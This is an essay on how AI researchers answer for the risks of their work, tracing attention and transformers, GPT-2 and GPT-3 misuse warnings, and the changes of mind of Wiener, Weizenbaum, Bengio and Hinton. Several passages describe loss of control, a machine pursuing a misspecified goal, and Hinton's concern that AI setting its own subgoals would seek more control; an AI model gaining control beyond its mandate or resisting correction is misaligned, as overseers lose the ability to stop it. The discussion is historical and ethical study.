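# Researchers' Responsibility for the Risks of Their Work: How the Scientists Who Built AI Came to Address Its Dangers

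## What researchers are asked to answer for

Researchers' responsibility for the risks of their work is a long-standing topic in the ethics of science. It concerns downstream risk, the possible harm that arises when other people use research, misuse it, build on it or run it badly. Physicists argued about this responsibility after the atomic bomb, and biologists did so when they learned to splice genes. The argument is unusual in artificial intelligence (AI) because some of the people who warn most urgently about the technology also invented large parts of it.

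Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, his essay on his change of mind, connects his own laboratory's work to today's chatbots. His work on a technique called attention, he writes, "gave rise to Transformers, which power LLMs". LLMs, or large language models, are programs that learn to predict the next word from huge quantities of text, and products such as ChatGPT run on them. Each step from that research to those products was someone's decision, and the people who made these decisions knew very different things.

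### From a translation problem to an agent on the internet

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) was an attempt to fix a weakness in translation software. Earlier neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, encoded each sentence as a single list of numbers of fixed length and wrote the translation from that list. They garbled long sentences. When a test sentence described a doctor who could admit patients because of his status as a health care worker, the older network wrote in French that he could do so because of his state of health.

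The new network kept a separate list of numbers, $h_j$, for each source word $j$ and its surroundings. Before it wrote word $i$ of the translation, it took a weighted sum of all the lists, $c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1, and the network learned in training to set them so that it drew heavily on the source words that mattered for word $i$. This weighting, called attention, raised the network's BLEU score, a measure of how closely a machine's output matches human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

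Dzmitry Bahdanau was an intern in Bengio's laboratory, Kyunghyun Cho worked on the project with him, and Canadian public agencies helped fund it. Their paper doesn't discuss harm, and it is hard to see what they would have said about it. Comparing every output word with every source word took little computation for sentences of 15 to 40 words, but they thought the computation required might limit attention's use in other tasks. Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?* quotes Bahdanau's later remark that he "did not have the foresight" to see attention as the core operation of a network.

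*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a model that uses attention alone to relate words to each other instead of reading them one after another. Nearly all of the eight researchers worked at Google. Because the transformer handles all the words of a training sentence at once, engineers can spread the training over many processors. The large version trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips and beat every earlier system at English-to-German translation.

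The researchers who introduced the transformer had more reason than the three in Montreal to expect wide use. They tested it on grammatical parsing, announced plans to apply it to images, audio and video, and put their code online. Their paper does not mention harm either. They could foresee that the method would spread, but in 2017 it was much harder to foresee what a network about 800 times larger would do when trained on text from the internet.

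From 2019 on, no AI researcher could claim that the possibility of misuse had never come up. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced OpenAI's GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and listed malicious uses for it: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI at first withheld the full model, though it admitted that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the work and that it was not sure its decision was right. In a follow-up six months later, OpenAI reported that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built a similar model and had independently decided to withhold the large versions. OpenAI also monitored public forums for abuse, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) records discussion of misuse there but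 no direct misuse.

GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, discusses phishing, disinformation and fraudulent essays at some length. GPT-3's makers predicted that researchers would eventually build models consistent and steerable enough to attract more malicious users. They also warned that misuse is "somewhat difficult to anticipate", since people use models in settings their designers never considered. They therefore knew what kinds of harm to expect, but not when it would happen or who would be hurt. That is enough knowledge to justify taking precautions, though not to tell which ones will matter.

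ChatGPT made such a model available to the public in late 2022, and the number of people making choices then grew quickly. Bengio points out that a little further training can turn a harmless system into a malicious one at almost no cost, and that programmers soon found cheap ways to turn a chatbot into an agent, a program that pursues a goal by acting on the internet. One such agent is OpenClaw, which carries out a user's instructions using tools and plugins. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) considers a case in which a message containing confidential information goes to the wrong group. The fault may lie in the user's vague instruction, the agent's planning, the plugin that fetched the information or the system's configuration. None of these possible faults lies with the researchers in Montreal in 2014, though the agent would not exist without them or others like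 them.

### What can go wrong, and the research that bears on it

The misdirected message is an accident, in which carelessness or error caused harm that no one wanted. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, as when a fraudster has a language model write phishing emails. Loss of control means that a highly autonomous system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot correct or stop it. Bengio names all three as possible routes to catastrophe. A fourth kind of harm, harm to society, requires neither bad intent nor a malfunction and builds up over a great many uses that may each look innocent. GPT-3's developers found that the model was more likely to follow 83% of the 388 occupations they tested with a male word than a female one. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports a discussion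 in which participants asked which jobs such models should and should not automate.

The kind of harm affects whom people blame. When someone misuses an AI system to commit fraud, for example, many people would put most of the blame on the fraudster, who freely chose to do it, rather than on the researcher. If people lose control of an AI system, there is no such person to blame, and the builders (the researchers and engineers who make AI systems more capable, and the companies that employ them) are closest to the damage. Blame fits harm to society least well, since there may be no single act that caused it.

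Capability research, such as the work on attention and the transformer, is meant to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research is meant to make them less likely to cause serious harm; the tool OpenAI published for detecting GPT-2's output is a modest example. Much safety research concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The two kinds of research overlap. A model that follows its user's intentions more reliably is better aligned by this definition, but it is also the kind of steerable model that OpenAI expected malicious users to want when it built GPT-3. The name of a researcher's team therefore does not settle what she must answer for. Much of both kinds of research now happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models of their time.

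### Causing a harm and answering for it

Causal responsibility is a matter of fact. A person has it for an outcome if their actions helped bring it about. By his own account of the events that led to large language models, Bengio has some causal responsibility for whatever harm they do, and so, to a lesser degree, do the agencies that funded his laboratory. Bahdanau believes that attention was inevitable once chips were fast enough. If he is right, the 2014 paper may have changed the timing of the outcome more than the outcome itself, but it still helped bring it about.

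Moral responsibility, the kind that warrants praise or blame, requires more than having contributed to an outcome. Usually the person must have acted freely and either known what might follow or been in a position where they ought to have known. Going ahead despite knowing can be recklessness, and failing to think of it can be negligence. These conditions apply very differently to the people in the chain. The Montreal group contributed a great deal but is hard to blame for the paper. OpenAI had put the dangers in writing in 2019 and 2020, so judging its conduct depends on whether its precautions were adequate for those dangers.

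Bengio judges himself more severely. He calls himself "wrong and short-sighted" for having ignored dual use, the potential of knowledge or tools to serve both good and harmful ends. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that he "should have been seeing ahead" earlier (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Pioneer Admits*, 2026). He faults himself less for any one paper than for decades of not asking whether his work could do harm, and for carrying on as before in the years after 2019, when he had read a book-length argument about losing control of AI. His self-criticism could therefore be right even if he was not at fault for the 2014 paper.

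All this is backward-looking responsibility, which concerns who deserves blame or praise for what has already happened. In *The future of AI in our hands?*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) distinguish it from forward-looking responsibility, the duty to guide what has not happened yet. A person can have the second without the first, as a passer-by may have to help at an accident that somebody else caused. Persson and Hedlund borrow five principles from climate ethics for sharing out such duties: effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability. They find that ability counts whichever principle one prefers. They expect effectiveness, which depends closely on ability, to place more of the duty on big companies and the governments of rich countries than on most individuals.

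On this reasoning, Bengio's duties today depend mainly on what he knows and who listens to him, so someone who doesn't blame him at all for what he did in 2014 could still think he has considerable duties now. He has turned to safety research, and he told Fortune (2026) in January that the results had raised his optimism "by a big margin".

### When many people contribute

The chain of contributions from Montreal to a misdirected message includes three authors, then eight, then a company's staff, the makers of plugins and whoever typed the instruction. Philosophers call it the problem of many hands when so many people contribute to an outcome that no one seems answerable for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in a 1980 article about public officials.

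The difficulty is partly practical, because someone has to find out who did what, but it also comes from how people ordinarily define responsibility. A common test is whether a person could have prevented the outcome by acting otherwise. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) shows that in group decisions, nobody is often responsible by this test. In a simplified version of its example, two factories each release enough pollutant to ruin a river, so each owner can truthfully say that the river would have been ruined anyway. An AI company that defends a risky model by saying a rival would have built it makes the same argument, which most people would not accept from the factory owners.

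Manufacturers of autonomous systems that learn have a further excuse, because such a system may act in ways they could not foresee. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for this problem in 2004. The excuse holds for a particular act, but it is a weaker defence of the decision to release the system, because a company can know that its product will sometimes do things nobody predicted.

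In *When Intent Isn’t Enough*, Williams-Jones, a bioethicist at Bengio's university, proposes a more useful way to divide responsibility for dual-use research. He holds that sharing responsibility does not reduce it, and he asks who is in a position to notice a risk and what they can then do. Researchers shape how knowledge is produced and which risks are foreseeable. Funders and institutions set the incentives. Governments regulate particular uses, often only after the technology is in circulation. Applied to the chain, this approach places little responsibility on Bahdanau, an intern in 2014, and much more on the people at OpenAI who decided what to release, to whom and when, because no one else could make those decisions for them.

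### What a researcher owes, and who should decide

Who should set the agenda for AI safety is a separate question from what researchers owe to the people their work may later harm. Setting the agenda means deciding which risks to study, which remedies to try and what counts as safe enough. People often treat the two questions as one, as though whoever built a technology must also be in charge of making it safe. But a drug company has a duty to test its drugs, and few people conclude that it should make the final decision on whether they are sold.

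Bengio accepts a heavy duty for himself, and with $30 million in funding he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. Yet Fortune reports that he also wants independent third parties to examine the companies' safety methods. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a reply on the site fast.ai, endorsed the similar view that judging malicious uses takes a team from several fields with a knowledge of their history. Conversely, someone may think the builders are blameless and still want them to lead because they understand the systems best.

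Persson and Hedlund argue that it makes little moral sense to tell people that they are responsible for something but have no say in it. If they are right, AI builders who have a duty to take precautions must have enough influence to take them, which is far less than the power to make the final decision.

Some people think a scientist's only special duties are those of the job, such as reporting data honestly, and that the people who choose how the work is used are responsible for those uses. The main opposing view is that scientists, like everyone else, must not expose others to unreasonable risk, including risks from the foreseeable uses of their findings. Some critics of the AI companies go further and say that a researcher who expects grave harm should refuse the work or leave. Others reply that somebody else would do the work.

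People disagree about who should set the agenda. Some want builders to lead because they know the systems best and encounter new dangers first. Others would leave the decision to the public and to outside experts who neither build the most capable systems nor work for those who do, because builders have a stake in the answer and other people bear much of the risk.

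## How people who built AI came to warn about it

The term "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, but scientists were warning about their own machines before then. In 1947, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), publicly refused to give a missile project a paper he had written.

### Wiener's refusal

During the Second World War, Wiener developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun, and he later founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for a government defence committee. Wiener refused in *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), an open letter to the *Atlantic Monthly*.

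By custom, scholars gave scientific information to anyone who seriously asked for it. Wiener thought the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had ended this custom, because nobody could still regard giving out information as "a necessarily innocent act". He believed the atomic scientists had given unlimited power to the people they trusted least with it. He also thought that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians and would not protect anyone at home.

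Wiener also conceded that his refusal would not keep the man from getting the paper. It belonged to a government organisation, the man could ask for it there, and "with sufficient effort you can obtain my material". Wiener called his protest pro forma, but he was glad that the paper was out of print because this let him raise the moral question. He made the letter public so that other scientists who received similar requests could decide for themselves. He added that he did not expect to publish any more work that "irresponsible militarists" could use to do damage.

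Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the Trotskyist paper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but inconsistent. He argued that nobody can tell which findings will have military uses, so a scientist who suppresses some of them for that reason ought to suppress them all. He also disagreed that the generals were mainly to blame, because scientists, including Einstein, had alerted the armed forces to nuclear fission and pushed the bomb programme past slow military bureaucrats. Research had also become a collective enterprise that only governments and big companies could afford, and Harvard, MIT and Columbia had taken in more than $200 million in research contracts during the war. Fenwick thought one man acting on his conscience could make only a "brave but utopian gesture" against that system.

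The first objection is stronger against Wiener's promise about future publications than against the letter itself, because the man who requested his paper had told him what it was for. The objection about collective research is harder to answer. It resembles the replaceability argument, which holds that refusing changes little because someone else would do the work, and Wiener had already partly conceded that.

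Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017) reports that because Norbert Wiener turned down all Defense Department grants, he did not lead the American centres of cybernetics, which grew up in two military-funded laboratories, one of them at MIT. He decided to go from what he later called "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity", and in 1949 he warned Walter Reuther, the leader of the car workers' union, in a letter that automation could put large numbers of industrial workers out of a job.

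### The checkers program and the genie

In 1947 Wiener was worried about the people who would use a machine, and by 1960 he was also worried about the machine itself. His *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) took as its main example an IBM program that played checkers. A simple program of this kind scores each possible move, for instance with $\sum_k w_k f_k$, where each $f_k$ measures something such as pieces gained or freedom to move and the weight $w_k$ sets how much that counts. It then plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops playing from time to time to review past games and work out which weights would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the IBM program could beat its programmer.

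Wiener thought that a machine's makers could not always step in and change its course, because a machine can act much faster than people can work out what it is doing. Their criticism may come long after it could be of any use. He rejected the common assumption that nothing could come out of a machine that its makers had not put in, and that they could therefore always control it.

Wiener also concluded that a machine could achieve the goal it was given and still harm the people who set it. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, he wrote, the owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight from war games could win on points but sacrifice the nation, if the rules for victory did not match what the country actually wanted. Wiener wrote that anyone who starts a machine too fast to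 interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives by following the programmer's rules. Samuel said that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

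Samuel was surely right that his program did not want anything. But Wiener's bottle factory doesn't want anything either, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do. Wiener expected trouble from precisely the subsidiary intentions that Samuel mentions in passing. The two men largely agreed about how the program worked, but disagreed about whether writing the rules gives someone control over the results.

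Samuel followed the progress of computers for two decades after his exchange with Wiener and never came to share Wiener's fears. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, when he was at Stanford, a mathematician asked him to comment on an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener. Samuel (1981) praised that paper but saw in the later ones "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and he judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified. He also admitted that computers had become far better at handling information than Wiener expected, and that Wiener would have worried even more had he foreseen this.

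### What ELIZA's users taught Weizenbaum

Joseph Weizenbaum's change of mind came from how people reacted to his own program, and had little to do with how clever computers might become. In 1966 he described ELIZA, a simple program at MIT that could imitate a psychotherapist, and noted that some people were very hard to convince that it was not human. He described how this affected him in a book published a decade later, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes a passage in which he says he had not known that a few minutes with such a program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". ben-Aaron (1985), in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, likewise traces the book to those reactions.

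Weizenbaum argued in the book that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers can do them. He set no upper limit on machine intelligence. He opposed computer psychotherapy because he feared that it would teach patients to see themselves as objects. Stephen Downes, a later commentator, describes two tests Weizenbaum proposed for identifying research that scientists should reject, and finds them weaker than the rest of the argument. One test rules out work that ought to disgust any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer. The other rules out work with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee, and Weizenbaum's example was automatic speech recognition.

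John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and led the AI laboratory at Stanford, wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. In a March draft, McCarthy (1976) complained that the book used computing to support the idea that the scientific view of the world is morally wrong, and that Weizenbaum repeatedly made extreme statements and then contradicted them. He also linked the book to the New Left and to quarrels over appointments at MIT. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, called such tactics "simply indecent". He replied that he had nothing against science but objected to treating it, or any other system of thought, as the only legitimate way to see the world.

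Two days later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) conceded that he had overstated the case for science as the main source of knowledge, and said he would drop the line about the New Left unless he could put it better. His main concern was a movement for "technology assessment." He believed that it was trying to get the power to approve or forbid scientific work, and that Weizenbaum was helping it. He argued that once people regard a colleague's research on computer therapy as obscene, they start to ask how to prevent it. He asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure that he was not guilty of obscenity himself.

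The question was fair, because a great deal of research has effects that nobody can fully foresee and that are hard to undo. Weizenbaum's second test, taken literally, might have ruled out the 2014 work on attention. For example, he expected governments to use speech recognition to listen in on telephone calls. He had reason to, since the press had reported in 1975 that the National Security Agency was already sorting intercepted cables and telexes by computer. But the same technology, which Hinton's students later helped make work, lets people dictate messages to their phones.

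McCarthy's reply does not address the observation about ELIZA's users that prompted the dispute. Benjamin Kuipers, a young researcher at MIT's AI laboratory, judged the book more mildly. He wrote in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"* (1976) that the book's "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" hid some important concerns.

### The profession takes up the question

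In 2008 Eric Horvitz convened a panel of leading researchers to discuss the long-term future of AI. He was then president of the field's professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI described the panel's task as addressing "the myths and potential realities" of public anxieties. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The organisers chose it partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of splicing genes.

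Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel's members were sceptical about any large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. One group wanted to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The panel still favoured research on ways to verify what complex systems will do, and it recommended preparing for malicious software that could learn and reason, which the chairs believed nobody had yet built. The panel's calm made sense at the time, because AI scientists were openly calling the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

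Bart Selman, who co-chaired the panel with Horvitz, recalls in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that in 2009 the warnings came from outside the field and sounded alarmist to the people in it. Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines had at last begun to see and hear. Neural networks, the core idea behind this success, dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had given up on them before computing power and data grew by several orders of magnitude. Selman admits that the field had not predicted the advance. Researchers also did not agree on what to do next. The panel did lead to a long-running series of reviews, which Horvitz (2014) describes in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

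Around the same time, Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, was pressing his colleagues on a question most of them had not addressed: "What if we succeed?" He argued, as Wiener had with his bottle factory example, that a highly capable machine would pursue even a badly chosen objective.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought researchers to Asilomar again. They adopted the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. Under these principles, the designers and builders of advanced AI have a responsibility to shape the moral implications of its use and misuse. People should also avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI can become, and should place strict controls on systems that improve themselves, a prospect the 2009 panel had doubted. The principles were not binding, and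 a researcher could agree with all of them and still think that the danger was a problem for the next century.

### Bengio in 2023

Bengio says he used to expect human-level AI to take decades to centuries, and he had other reasons not to worry. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to enjoy large benefits long before any danger arose. He also thought human-level AI would probably look so different from the methods of the time that nobody could yet design safety measures for it.

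In 2019, Yoshua Bengio read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about losing control of AI. He says that he understood its argument intellectually but did not take in what it meant for his own career. He thought a few adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, would be enough. Meanwhile, he kept trying to give neural networks the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call system 2.

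When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed. The best systems had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected, and they could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reasoned visibly better, although as far as he could tell OpenAI had changed nothing fundamental and had only used more computing power, longer training and more or better data.

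This last point probably weakened his old view more than any single clever answer did. Bengio had argued in his papers that system 2 reasoning needed ingredients that neural networks lacked. If reasoning improved with scale alone, the gap was smaller than he had thought, and he had already spent two years on a new training method that might close it. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He gives no calculation for either figure, so they are best read as the judgement of someone who knew the methods well and had just badly misjudged them.

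His other reasons also no longer held after he revised the date. A danger that may arrive within five years can precede most of the benefits, and it may well come from methods that people already use. Bengio read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. That spring he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

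He blames human nature more than the evidence for how long he ignored the dangers. Researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work, he writes, and it is painful to think that the work may be destructive, so they reach for reassuring arguments. He was blunter with Time, saying it was as if somebody had told him he had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". But he rejected the BBC's headline claim that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and said he had never told the BBC or anyone else in the media that he did.

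This explains how a person might resist a true conclusion, but it does not show that the conclusion is true, and Bengio concedes that bias may still be affecting his thinking. He therefore separates scientific caution from practical caution. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction a 10% chance and thought it conservative to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio wants scientists to avoid claims they cannot support, but he agrees with Szilard about taking precautions. His case for them can therefore hold even if the 5-to-20-year forecast is wrong.

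### Hinton and two kinds of regret

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun. He had begun working on neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972. Google bought his company for $44 million in 2013 and hired him. For most of that time he assumed computer models were less powerful than the brain, but he stopped believing this in the spring of 2023.

Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that Hinton's main reason was the way digital systems share knowledge. Engineers can run many copies of one model on different computers. Because the copies are identical, they can pass on what each has learned as numbers, so that "whenever one learns anything, all the others know it". People have to explain things to each other, which is slow. Bengio, who took up this argument from a lecture by Hinton, puts the information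 rate of human speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, reading out the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 at 16 bits each would take almost twenty years without a break.

Hinton was also struck that models with far fewer connections than the brain seemed to know a thousand times as much as any person. He expected trouble once such systems could set their own subgoals, because gaining more control helps achieve nearly any goal. In March 2023 he told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less.

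At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he was leaving Google, partly because he was 75 and partly because he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he had no complaint against the company, which he called a "proper steward" of the technology. He said he consoled himself about his own role with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. Calling this an excuse suggests that he did not rely on it heavily, though he plainly believed that others would have done the work. He thought that stopping development might be rational but that it was naive to expect it while companies and countries compete. He had not signed the open letter that Bengio signed, but he too wanted companies to hold off scaling up until they knew whether they could control the result.

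Bengio told Time that he and Hinton had reached the same conclusion, or nearly the same, "without talking to each other". Their agreement is more impressive than if one had persuaded the other, but their conclusions were not independent, because they had shared a research programme for decades and were reacting to the same few products. Their timelines also differed slightly. Time reported that both men expected AI to outperform people within 5 to 20 years, but Bengio was 90% confident in his range. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton gave a 50% chance and added that, since a year had passed, his guess was now 4 to 19 years.

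Hinton gave that interview in Stockholm, where he was about to receive the Nobel Prize in Physics. CKPGToday's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reports that at a press conference there, he said he felt no "guilty regret", meaning regret for doing something he knew at the time he shouldn't do. "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again," he said. He did regret that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the cleverest people, was coming faster than he had expected, and that he had not considered safety earlier.

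The distinction is real, and it clears Hinton of recklessness but leaves open whether he was negligent. Hinton himself told his interviewer that Alan Turing had seen the problem in the early 1950s, and Wiener published his version of the warning in *Science* in 1960, so it was available throughout Hinton's career. Hinton explains that most people don't think about such a problem "until it gets close".

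Another reason may have been a habit he recommended to young researchers. He said that he was "very good at ignoring what other people say", and he had persisted with neural networks while nearly everyone in computer science called them nonsense. The habit served him well as a scientist, but it may also have made him less likely to listen to warnings.

### From warning to new work

Bengio and Hinton have both continued to work on the dangers of AI. LawZero, which Bengio founded in 2025, is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. One intended use is to check whether an AI agent's next action is likely to cause harm. The design follows from his conclusion in 2023 that if nobody can yet make an agent controllable, one option is to build something that is not an agent. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report.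 Hinton has mostly used his fame to warn about the risks, and he briefed Congress in September 2026.

That same month the two men, both among the field's most honoured scientists, published a joint paper that treated an intelligence explosion as a serious prospect. Their co-authors included scientists from the AI labs, where such an explosion would happen. Seventeen years earlier, in 2009, a panel of the field's leading researchers had wanted to reassure the public about the idea.

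### What changed their minds

Each of these accounts includes new evidence. Wiener pointed to Hiroshima and later to the checkers program, Weizenbaum to how people behaved with ELIZA, and Bengio to ChatGPT and GPT-4. In each case, something unexpected, often close to the builder's own work, undermined an assumption that had let him carry on. But evidence cannot fully explain their warnings, because others saw the same things and drew the opposite conclusion. Samuel knew the checkers program better than Wiener did, and LeCun knew neural networks as well as Bengio and Hinton did, yet neither was alarmed.

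Shorter timelines to human-level AI explain the warnings of 2023 well, but not the earlier ones. Wiener refused to help with missiles that were already under development, and Weizenbaum objected to an existing program and to uses that people were proposing at the time. Neither needed a forecast of human-level AI. Bengio and Hinton did need such a forecast, because they had never dismissed the possibility of losing control but had thought it was remote.

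All four were senior and secure. Wiener was 52 when he wrote his letter, Weizenbaum was 53 when his book came out, and Bengio and Hinton were 59 and 75 when they gave their warnings. A reputation makes it easier to speak and much easier to get a hearing, but McCarthy was eminent too, and Samuel was 58 when he wrote his refutation. Seniority seems to be a better explanation for why the public heard these four than for why they changed their minds.

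Freedom from an employer plays a similar role. Wiener, Weizenbaum and Bengio were professors, and Bengio told Time that he had stayed at his university because he wanted "to be free in what I do". Hinton left Google in order to talk, but he had already told CBS about his shorter timeline and the difficulty of control while he worked there. Samuel dismissed Wiener in 1960 while at IBM, which sold computers, and still held the same opinion at Stanford in 1981, so IBM's business probably doesn't explain his view. Independence seems mainly to make it easier for people to say what they already believe. Researchers who have recently resigned from AI companies over safety had less to fall back on than Hinton did.

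This account relies on what a few famous men said about themselves, often years later. It also overrepresents people who became worried. Journalists want to print the story of someone who changes his mind about his life's work, whereas a researcher who considered the same arguments in 2023 and went back to work unconvinced has little reason to write an essay about it. Samuel and McCarthy wrote down their reasons mainly because Wiener and Weizenbaum provoked them. These accounts can show how a builder comes to be worried, but not how often it happens, or whether the people who became worried judged the evidence better than those who did not.

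## Do scientists answer for the uses of their work? Two views

In 1947, the year Norbert Wiener published his refusal, the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman argued almost the opposite in his essay "Scientists and Social Responsibility". Bridgman, who had just won the Nobel Prize, denied that scientists have a duty to make sure society uses their discoveries well. On this view, scientists are responsible for the soundness of their work, and society is responsible for what it does with the results. In 1948, when many physicists felt guilty about the atomic bomb, *Time* printed his remark that "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there" (quoted in Jalloh, 2024, *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*).

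### Why scientists might leave the uses to others

Bridgman rejected such a duty for political as well as scientific reasons. If scientists had a duty to control the uses of their discoveries, he reasoned, society would have a right to demand that they do so and to punish them if they failed. He thought a free society had no such right over anyone's work. According to Jalloh, he wanted politicians and officials to control those uses through their existing power to choose which research to fund and which industries to regulate.

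He also thought that knowledge was too valuable to hamper. He wrote that understanding nature takes everything a person has, so "man can dare to accept no handicaps". Hardly anyone accepts the literal meaning of this, that no harm could ever justify holding back an inquiry. A more moderate version is that science works badly when scientists must answer for the uses of their work, and that society would lose more from the slower progress than it gained from the extra caution. A biologist who had to rule out every misuse of a finding about viruses might never develop a vaccine from it.

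Scientists who tried to judge the uses of their work would also often be guessing. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, is famous for saying that "the physicists have known sin". Yet in the same lecture, *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), he said that no scientist can hope to evaluate what his research will eventually do for other people, except that it will produce knowledge if it is sound. He had nothing against scientists taking responsibility for the results of their work, but he thought this had achieved very little and would achieve little in future. At worst, he thought, it gave them an excuse to meddle in matters they knew nothing about. He said a scientist's true responsibility is to "the integrity and vigor of his science".

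Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, added an argument from efficiency. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compared the way scientists organise themselves to the way an economy produces goods. If scientists stopped hearing about each other's results, he argued, each would carry on for a while with the problems suggested by what they already knew, but these would soon run out and science would come to a standstill. Scientists must therefore be coordinating their work, and they do it without a plan, because each of them adjusts to what the others have found. Polanyi called this "mutual adjustment of independent initiatives". The step from attention to the transformer is a fair example, since Google's researchers built on what the Montreal group had published.

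Polanyi's argument is a good reason not to let a central planner choose scientists' problems, but a much weaker reason for scientists to ignore risks. A free market also works by mutual adjustment, and that doesn't excuse manufacturers from caring whether their products are poisonous.

Jacob Bronowski, a mathematician who had gone to Japan in 1945 with a mission for the British Chiefs of Staff, argued in *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist* (1956) that a scientist should not decide alone to withhold an invention from the nation. He reasoned that the decision belongs to the nation, because British voters elected 630 members of parliament to make policy and did not elect the staff of Harwell, the country's atomic research centre. His example was Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. People who complain that scientists should have kept a discovery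 to themselves do not admire Fuchs, yet he did what they ask of every scientist: "he decided what to do with a scientific invention". Bronowski thought Einstein, by contrast, acted correctly in 1939 when he told President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and left the decision to him.

Bronowski still held scientists responsible for far more than Bridgman did. He said that scientists, himself included, had acquiesced in the abuse of science. He thought each scientist had a right, and even a duty, to refuse research he believed to be wrong, and that governments must make sure he could still earn a living. He also thought scientists had to explain to voters what was going on in laboratories, because voters could not make good decisions about things they did not understand. Winston Churchill's directive setting up the British atomic project began, "Though personally satisfied with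 the power of existing explosives". Bronowski thought this showed that even an intelligent man might not grasp what it means to multiply an explosion by a million.

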